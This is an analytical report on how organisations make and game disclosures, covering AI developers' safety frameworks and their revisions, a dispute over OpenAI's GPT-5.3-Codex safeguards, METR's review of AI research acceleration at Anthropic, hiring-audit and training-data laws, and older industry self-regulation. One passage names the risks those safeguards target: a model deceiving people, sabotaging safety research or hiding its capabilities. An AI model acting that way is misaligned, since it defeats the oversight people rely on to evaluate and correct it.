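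Such a clause has some logic, because a developer that holds back its own model protects fewer people if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But the clause also lets each developer cite another's lower standards to justify lowering its own. Suppose three companies have the same clause, and one releases a model with weak filters. The second lowers its standards to just above the first's, and the third to just above the second's. All three have followed their frameworks, but the public has much less protection than any of the original documents described.

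Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023, its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a promise to pause training more powerful models if the company couldn't make them adequately safe. The third version dropped this general promise, keeping a commitment to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also argued that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

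All this may be right. A careful company that stops while careless ones continue may well leave the world worse off. But competitors also existed in 2023, and a promise to pause was valuable to readers mainly because it would hold even when pausing would hurt the company. Employees who joined because of that promise, or politicians who took it as a sign that the industry could restrain itself, relied on a weaker commitment than they thought.

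Neither company had reached the point at which its old framework would have required it to halt, so neither can be said to have broken its word, but the promises also never had a chance to cause a pause. The timing problem described earlier, in which a pledge is easy to make and the temptation to break it comes later, explains these revisions fairly well. Each company wrote down what it was prepared to do at the time, then revised the text when the likely sacrifice grew.

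The revised Anthropic policy led to new disclosures, in particular regular reports on the risks of its models. But under it the company still doesn't seem willing to slow down by itself. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

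### The first year under SB 53

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law's main effect on them was to introduce penalties for violating frameworks that they could previously ignore.

Companies could still choose which document would legally bind them. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further. Separating the two is reasonable because they serve different purposes, and it lets a company make ambitious promises without a lawyer striking them out. But breaking the voluntary policy doesn't automatically break the law, and in February Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing the framework that California enforces.

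The first public accusation came within weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied safeguards that the framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

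OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's system card.

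That reply depends on OpenAI's own reading of the text and its own test result. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on stand-in tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal safety advisory group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes it harder to accept a confident claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the kind of autonomy the framework describes, though it doesn't prove that the model had it.

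Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the requirement was clear. Even if it was ambiguous, SB 53 allowed OpenAI to amend the sentence before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which only have to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

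The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nine months later, there was still no public ruling on who was right.

The case is mixed evidence on whether the framework influenced OpenAI. The company did publicly classify the model as High, which some people saw as bad publicity and others as a boast. It also wrote down its interpretation of the disputed rule, perhaps because a breach could now lead to a fine. But when, on the watchdog's reading, the rule conflicted with the release schedule, OpenAI interpreted the rule in a way that let it release the model. Outsiders could check that the system card and the framework used different words, but only OpenAI could check whether the model had the capability in question.

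### Was Anthropic's research going twice as fast?

Some of the most important thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. The threshold is met when two conditions both hold. Anthropic observes capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

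The best of Anthropic's older tests for automated research had *saturated*, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress. The company therefore had to estimate the speed of its own research, which no outsider can observe.

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and expected Anthropic to update the public version. Anthropic published a second report, of 186 pages, in August. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose, though he could only presume that it had not silently left out the worst.

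In the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. News outlets repeated this statement, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, which METR had access to. Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

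METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, says the August report understated the acceleration. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but calls it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Anthropic's public sentence would be hard to prove false, because 1.97 is less than 2, but the measurement was far too imprecise to tell the two numbers apart. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below its threshold, when its own staff thought it might already be above. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This is a familiar weakness of thresholds. The company had a reason to care which side of the line it was on, and readers could see only which side that was, much as a nutrition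 label shows them zero for 0.4 grams of trans fat.

METR's own estimate of the speed is also uncertain. In a second document that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the assessment team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other assumptions that fitted the data about equally well gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The comparison period also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, so this estimate does not settle whether the company had met its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the two documents together and thought it had.

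Outsiders could not have worked this out from the products. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its usual pace. That argument is much harder to sustain when the unreleased models are included. He adds that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in a system card six weeks before METR's assessment, so the company had not hidden that its research was accelerating.

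The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason if one thinks AI research is already moving too quickly, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

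Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, five days after METR's review, it announced that it had done so. The company based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

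A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this because expecting a doubling counts as much as observing one. But someone who read only the system card would have come away with nearly the opposite impression from an investor who read the filing.

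The dates don't show what prompted the announcement. METR's review or new internal results may have pushed the company to decide. The share sale gave it another reason, because a company that expected to cross a threshold it had publicly called important would have taken a legal risk by omitting that from its prospectus.

Investors could ask whether Anthropic had met its threshold only because its voluntary policy defined one. Securities law alone could not have supplied that threshold. OpenAI's employees and investors can ask a similar question about its High and Critical levels, but a developer that never publishes a threshold has nothing comparable to disclose, however fast its research is going.

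## What do companies that sell or use AI disclose when asked?

Only a few companies build frontier models, and journalists and investors read much of what those companies publish. Thousands of other companies sell products built on the models, or use AI for tasks such as sorting job applicants or warning nurses about patients. These companies rarely publish much about their systems until a customer asks or a law requires it.

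### Twenty-three questions from city hall

US public agencies may know very little about the AI systems they buy. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites research based on open-records requests to 42 agencies, which found that they lacked basic facts about their own algorithms, such as what data the makers had used for training.

State and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023, partly to get information about AI systems from vendors. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as intended use, training data and performance. The coalition has grown to more than 600 public bodies and keeps a searchable public register of completed FactSheets. In practice, a vendor that wants to join the coalition or sell to its members starts by filling in a FactSheet.

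Kuehnert and colleagues studied the 39 sheets that vendors submitted to the coalition by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. On training data, only seven sheets got the top score, while 10 got the middle score and 22 the lowest.

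Vendors were no better at disclosing performance. They gave no results on 21 sheets, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. When asked about their approach to responsible AI, many vendors left the box blank, pasted in a broken link or wrote that the work was "in progress".

Even the numbers vendors supplied were hard to use. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a city's chatbot gets 10,000 questions a month. If the vendor's test questions resembled the residents' questions, about 1,000 answers a month would be wrong. If the test questions were easier, the number could be several times higher, and the city couldn't tell from the sheet which was the case. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, which would have let others repeat the test.

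These scores measure how informative the sheets were, not whether they were true, so a detailed but false answer could have scored a 3. The coalition's own review mainly checks that the answers are complete, so it doesn't establish whether they are true either. A city that sees a sheet on the register may assume that someone has assessed the product, much as some app developers assumed Apple had checked their privacy labels.

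### Why vendors write advertisements

Vendors also use the register to promote their products. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet, and another wanted more room to show how its product differed from the competition. In answer to a question about performance, one company reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer would also want to know how many of the faster reports contained mistakes.

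Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist in a small city said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem. Others wanted technical detail but doubted that their colleagues could interpret it. These buyers often looked instead for familiar security certificates, which provide little information about whether a model is accurate or biased.

Vendors also had reasons to leave things out. Anything a company writes to an American public body may become available under public records laws, and vendors feared that competitors would read it. One vendor called its methods "our edge". Small firms were especially cautious because they had no legal department to tell them what was safe to share.

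Other vendors didn't have the information. Many build their products on a model from a company such as OpenAI and can't describe its training data because the developer hasn't told them. App developers had the same difficulty with components from other companies. Depending on another company's model is a good excuse for the gaps on training data. It is a much weaker excuse for the missing test results, because a vendor can test its own finished product, without the model developer's help, on the kind of permit application or resident's question it will handle.

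### A form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is useful if cities treat it as the start of a conversation and follow up on vague answers. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a city could ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to treat the form as a "gotcha". The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on these sheets alone. They suggest that governments add audits, trials or their own tests, and tell each other how past purchases turned out.

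This seems sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly what the participants said. They had chosen to join a coalition devoted to disclosure, so they were probably more willing to talk than the average vendor or city. Nobody has compared purchases made with and without a FactSheet, so it isn't known whether one has ever led a city to reject a bad product or negotiate a better one. The city also needs someone who knows what to ask next, and a town with one IT manager may file the FactSheet without asking anything further.

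### New York's missing bias audits

Since July 2023, City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers in the city to disclose information about software they use to score or rank people for jobs and promotions. As written, the law requires an employer to have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias before using it, and to repeat the audit every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance.

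The auditor mainly calculates *impact ratios*, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a low ratio. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, or what evidence the auditor should collect.

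For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites another count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide that its recruiters' judgement counts for as much as the software's score, and that it therefore needs no audit. It doesn't have to report that decision to anyone. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the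 employer is exempt or breaking the law.

Suppose that 5 out of 100 employers post an audit. If 50 of the 100 use a covered tool, 45 of the 95 that post nothing are breaking the law. If only six use one, just one of the 95 is breaking the law. A job applicant would see 95 websites without an audit in both cases. The unraveling argument depended on buyers knowing that every silent developer had a model to sell, but applicants in New York don't know which employers have anything to disclose. Even if an auditor has checked the software thoroughly, nobody routinely checks an employer's own judgement that it doesn't need an audit.

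Employers also have a reason to read the rules narrowly. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, and an employer can avoid providing that evidence by posting nothing. The individual fines look small by comparison. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) lists $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. But each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe as much as $374,000. That total might worry an employer if it expected the city to detect the violations.

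In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of those employers may have had a valid exemption, but a gap of that size suggests that the department hadn't looked very hard.

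The department relied heavily on complaints, but the audit found that it had received only two about hiring tools in about two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software that the employer never mentioned. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department accepted most of the recommendations, so enforcement may become stricter.

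### Britain's register of government algorithms

Britain began by asking its departments to report how they use algorithms, although a government can order its own departments to do so. In November 2021 it published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which a public body explains what a tool does, why it uses the tool and how the tool affects decisions. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes two parts, a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed account for experts. In 2020, an algorithm that estimated exam grades during the pandemic had favoured pupils at private schools, and the public outcry showed the risk of introducing such a tool without explaining it properly.

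Progress was slow while publication was voluntary. The team behind the standard tested it with public bodies in the first half of 2022 and had published six records by around the start of 2023, according to OPSI, the public-sector innovation arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The government said in 2024 that registration would become mandatory, but *The Guardian* reported that November that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the announcement.

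In 2025 the duty took effect for central government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. The government also committed to publishing a record by the end of the year for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March. It met the deadline, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, and by April 2026 there were 125 records.

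That is a large increase on six, but it isn't clear how many records there should be. The deadline covered tools that departments had already identified, and it left out the public bodies attached to those departments. A missing record wouldn't count as a failure if officials had overlooked the tool or decided that it fell outside the rules. New York City has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting, more AI or both.

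Each department also writes its own records. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports the government's statement that the records show how it uses reliable data and manages risks effectively. A department that trained a tool on poor data would be unlikely to say so. Still, a journalist or welfare claimant can learn a tool's name and purpose from a record, which is enough to start asking questions.

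Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. But a year later, researchers at the University of Sydney and elsewhere found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). British departments at least publish in one place and answer the same questions.

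### Labels for hospital software

American hospitals often get predictive tools as part of their patient records software. One common tool warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From January 2025, a federal rule required makers of certified records software to give users 31 "source attributes" about each predictive tool they supplied.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these attributes, including who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use, uses it isn't suitable for and the data used in training. The description had to be in plain language and available to users on screen or through a link. The rule drew on a label that a Duke University team had designed for its own sepsis tool, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

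Software makers that gave up certification to avoid the rule would have lost most of their market. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021.

The rule had been in place for less than two years when the federal office for health information technology, ASTP/ONC (2025), proposed removing the source attributes in December 2025. The office wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It also had not seen evidence that the labels had led hospitals to drop faulty algorithms or test them on local patients. When the office introduced the rule, it had estimated that better sepsis tools alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years.

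This is a poor result for the rule's supporters, but it is weak evidence that nobody used the labels. They had been available for less than a year, hospitals had no duty to publish records of who opened them, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often they were used. The claim that clinicians lacked the time or training to read them came from software makers, who wanted the requirement removed.

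A count of clinicians might also have missed the labels' main readers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), most of the public comments opposed removing the labels, and some pointed out that they were mainly for the committees that choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software. A nurse responding to an alert won't stop to study training data, but a committee might study it before the hospital switches the alert on. Some hospitals do have people who evaluate software this way. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and co-authors found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Their survey predates the labels, so it can't show whether the labels helped.

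Buyers and sellers mostly took opposite sides. The American Hospital Association opposed the proposal to remove the labels, according to TechTarget, while software makers had told the office that the requirement was a burden. The association's opposition suggests that hospitals found the labels useful, although buyers lose nothing by asking for information that someone else has to supply. The California Attorney General (2026) also objected to the proposal, arguing that transparency helps officials regulate such tools.

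The software makers argued more convincingly that the rule was unfair, because it covered certified records software but not similar tools that many other technology companies sold to hospitals. A hospital comparing two sepsis alerts might therefore have a full label for one and only marketing material for the other. Extending the rule to those companies would also have solved this problem, but ASTP/ONC said it lacked the legal authority to do so.

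The office removed the requirement in October 2026, effective 28 December. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the office also dropped the duty to manage the risks of these tools. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which removes 14 sets of certification requirements, not from removing the labels alone. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software makers, said it was pleased that the office had adopted some of its recommendations.

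Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on them. A small rural hospital with one realistic supplier may have to accept whatever information the supplier offers, and it is also less likely to have staff who can test the tool themselves.

Some of the most useful information did not come from labels. Medicare is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, according to figures in Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The public learned this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied treatment, so a label could have warned readers to look for such a pattern.

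### What gets a declaration filed

These schemes differ in too many ways for a clean test of what makes companies file. The comparison still gives some clues.

| Scheme | Who has to file | Main reason to file | What appeared | What silence tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | Vendors, when a member government asks | Winning customers | 39 sheets by October 2025, most of them thin on training data and performance | A buyer knows which vendor hasn't answered |
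| Local Law 144 | Employers whose software counts heavily enough in hiring | Fines, with weak enforcement | 18 audits among 391 employers | Almost nothing |
| UK recording standard | Central government departments and many attached bodies | A government order with a deadline | 125 records by April 2026 | Little, without a full list of tools |
| US source attributes | Makers of certified health records software | Keeping a certificate that hospitals need | 31 attributes required for each predictive tool, until December 2026 | The maker has probably broken the rule |

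A buyer can get an answer even when no law requires one, because the vendor wants the sale. The buyer can also ask again if the answer is vague, which a reader of a public register usually can't do. But each buyer has to ask separately, and a city that badly needs the product may accept a poor answer.

A public register lets outsiders count missing entries if they know who should be on it. New York has no central register of bias audits, so Wright and colleagues' students had to search employers' websites one at a time. Britain's pay gap site, by contrast, lets a newspaper compare thousands of employers in an afternoon. However, the FactSheets show that vendors write less when they expect competitors to read their answers.

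Disclosure seems to depend most on whether outsiders can tell who has to disclose. Anyone can look up whether a company's records software is certified, and the British government could name the departments that had to file, so neither the companies nor the departments could easily deny that the rule applied to them. In New York, the duty depends on how much weight recruiters give to a score, which only the employer knows.

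New York could fix much of this without inspecting any software by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement each year, even if the statement was only "we use no tool covered by this law". Some employers would get it wrong and a few would lie, but the city could compare each statement with job adverts, software contracts and the accounts of former recruiters. An employer with an unaudited tool could also no longer avoid the question by posting nothing.

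## How are declarations gamed, and what does that do to trust?

A New York employer that decides its hiring software isn't covered, and so posts no audit, hasn't published anything false. Organisations have many other ways to make a declaration useless without telling an outright lie. The tactics differ mainly in the weakness they exploit:

| Tactic | Weakness it exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
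| Vague wording | Nobody can prove the statement false | OpenAI's notice that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User |
| Boilerplate | The same text fits any product | Thousands of websites that used identical invalid privacy codes |
| Choosing the metric | The author decides what to measure | A vendor that reported the time its product saved but not the mistakes it made |
| Moving a definition | The author decides where the line is | Anthropic's security standard, narrowed about a week before it took effect |
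| Claiming not to be covered | Only the author knows whether the duty applies | New York employers that post no bias audit |
| Flooding the reader | Readers have little time or expertise | Chemical data sheets that workers only partly understood |
| Never updating | Readers can't see that the product has changed | iPhone privacy labels, which over 90% of apps left unchanged for three years |

Some of this is innocent, since a developer may write vaguely because it isn't sure of the facts, and many old labels are still right. But a law against false statements does little about most of these tactics. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, quotes a notice in which the broker Charles Schwab warned that its staff, directors, consultants or clients "may have" a stake in companies covered by its research. That is nearly always true of almost any broker, so the notice doesn't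 help a customer decide whether to trust a particular report.

### What AI companies wrote about their training data

Companies can use several of these tactics under AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed it. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that under rules like this, the required information doesn't serve the law's aims, nobody can properly enforce the duty to publish, and publication may not change what developers do.

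AB 2013 began in 2024 as a consumer protection bill. A committee argued that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data went into AI products. Other supporters later hoped it would also reduce bias, protect copyright and help workers. Meanwhile, lawmakers reduced the information required after industry groups objected. They replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the amount of data as a general range.

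Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer used her book. AB 2013 requires the developer to disclose whether its datasets include anything protected by copyright. Copyright applies as soon as someone writes a text, so for a model trained on much of the web, the answer is almost certainly yes. To find out about her own book, she would need a way to submit its title or a passage and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues note that no current policy requires this.

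OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted statements about their training data by early 2026. OpenAI listed publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data, a list that would describe almost any large language model's training data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, saying that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three statements was specific enough to guarantee protection for personal data or copyright.

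xAI sued to block the law. It argued that AB 2013 forces companies to reveal trade secrets, and that the law doesn't make clear how consumers would benefit. The first argument is hard to square with how little OpenAI and Google published. The second is close to what Shen and colleagues themselves think.

AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The attorney general could probably sue under California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so even a thousand violations would cost a developer at most $2.5 million. Private plaintiffs can't collect penalties, and have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure. A frank disclosure could cost far more, because copyright owners could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. A developer concerned only with cost therefore has good reason to publish as little as possible.

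Outsiders can't check much of this by questioning the model, since a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it. Even an inspector who can search the training data may be misled by the definition of "included". A simple search looks for exact runs of words from the book, but Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced passages by combining fragments, although none of those runs were in their training data. A developer that deleted every exact match could truthfully report that its search found nothing, and still sell a model that reproduces parts of the book.

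The European Union's AI Act addresses some of these problems by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a standard template for the summary in July 2025 and can fine developers that don't comply. The template makes summaries easier to compare, but a developer could still write "publicly available online content", or list thousands of sources in no useful order.

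Companies can also protect themselves by declaring too much. After the US required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because listing it is less likely to get a company into trouble than leaving it out. If every AI developer declares that its data may include copyrighted work, buyers can't use that statement to choose between them. Buyers may not have much choice anyway, since most developers train their models on as much of the web as they can.

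### Shelter for heavy polluters

A company can also hide behind industry-wide declarations. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies found that the public blamed all of them. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. At the end of the 1980s the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

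Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody outside the company had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that American plants have to report to the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each substance by its danger, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below what would be expected for its size, line of business and year, and compared members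 with chemical firms outside the scheme. Only 130 firms belonged in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but mostly among non-members.

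King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen". Campaigners can't pressure the worst polluters if every member looks the same, and a member that causes an accident can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that they didn't improve faster. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

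A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), supports this. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so this increase cancels out roughly three and a half years of progress. Because dirtier firms tend to join, the study used the characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict whether it would be a member. The estimate therefore assumes that a firm's other plants affect pollution at a given plant only through membership, which is debatable.

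The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents. Perhaps members took more care over accidents because the public notices an explosion and blames the whole industry, while few people notice routine emissions.

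The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, auditors checked that a company had a system for managing its environmental goals, but the scheme set no emissions level that the company had to reach. This may explain the findings.

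The association still chooses which figures to publicise. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 14% reduction in greenhouse gas *intensity* since 2017, along with falls in three other intensity measures. Intensity usually means the amount per unit of output. If output had grown by 20% over the same period, total emissions would have risen by about 3% despite the fall in intensity (1.2 × 0.86 = 1.03). Intensity is a reasonable measure of efficiency, but the exposure of people who live near a plant depends on its total emissions.

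### Advisers who admit a bias

An accurate declaration can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. The experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The other students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high.

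| What advisers were paid for | Did estimators know? | Average suggestion | Excess over the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | Over $7 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosing the conflict more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration, and estimators generally didn't discount the advice enough. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount the advice, or because they feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that examined both explanations.

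More specific warnings may not help much. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the person who supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read only that the person may have wanted to sway them "one way or another", or that the figure was random. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference. But with so few students in eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

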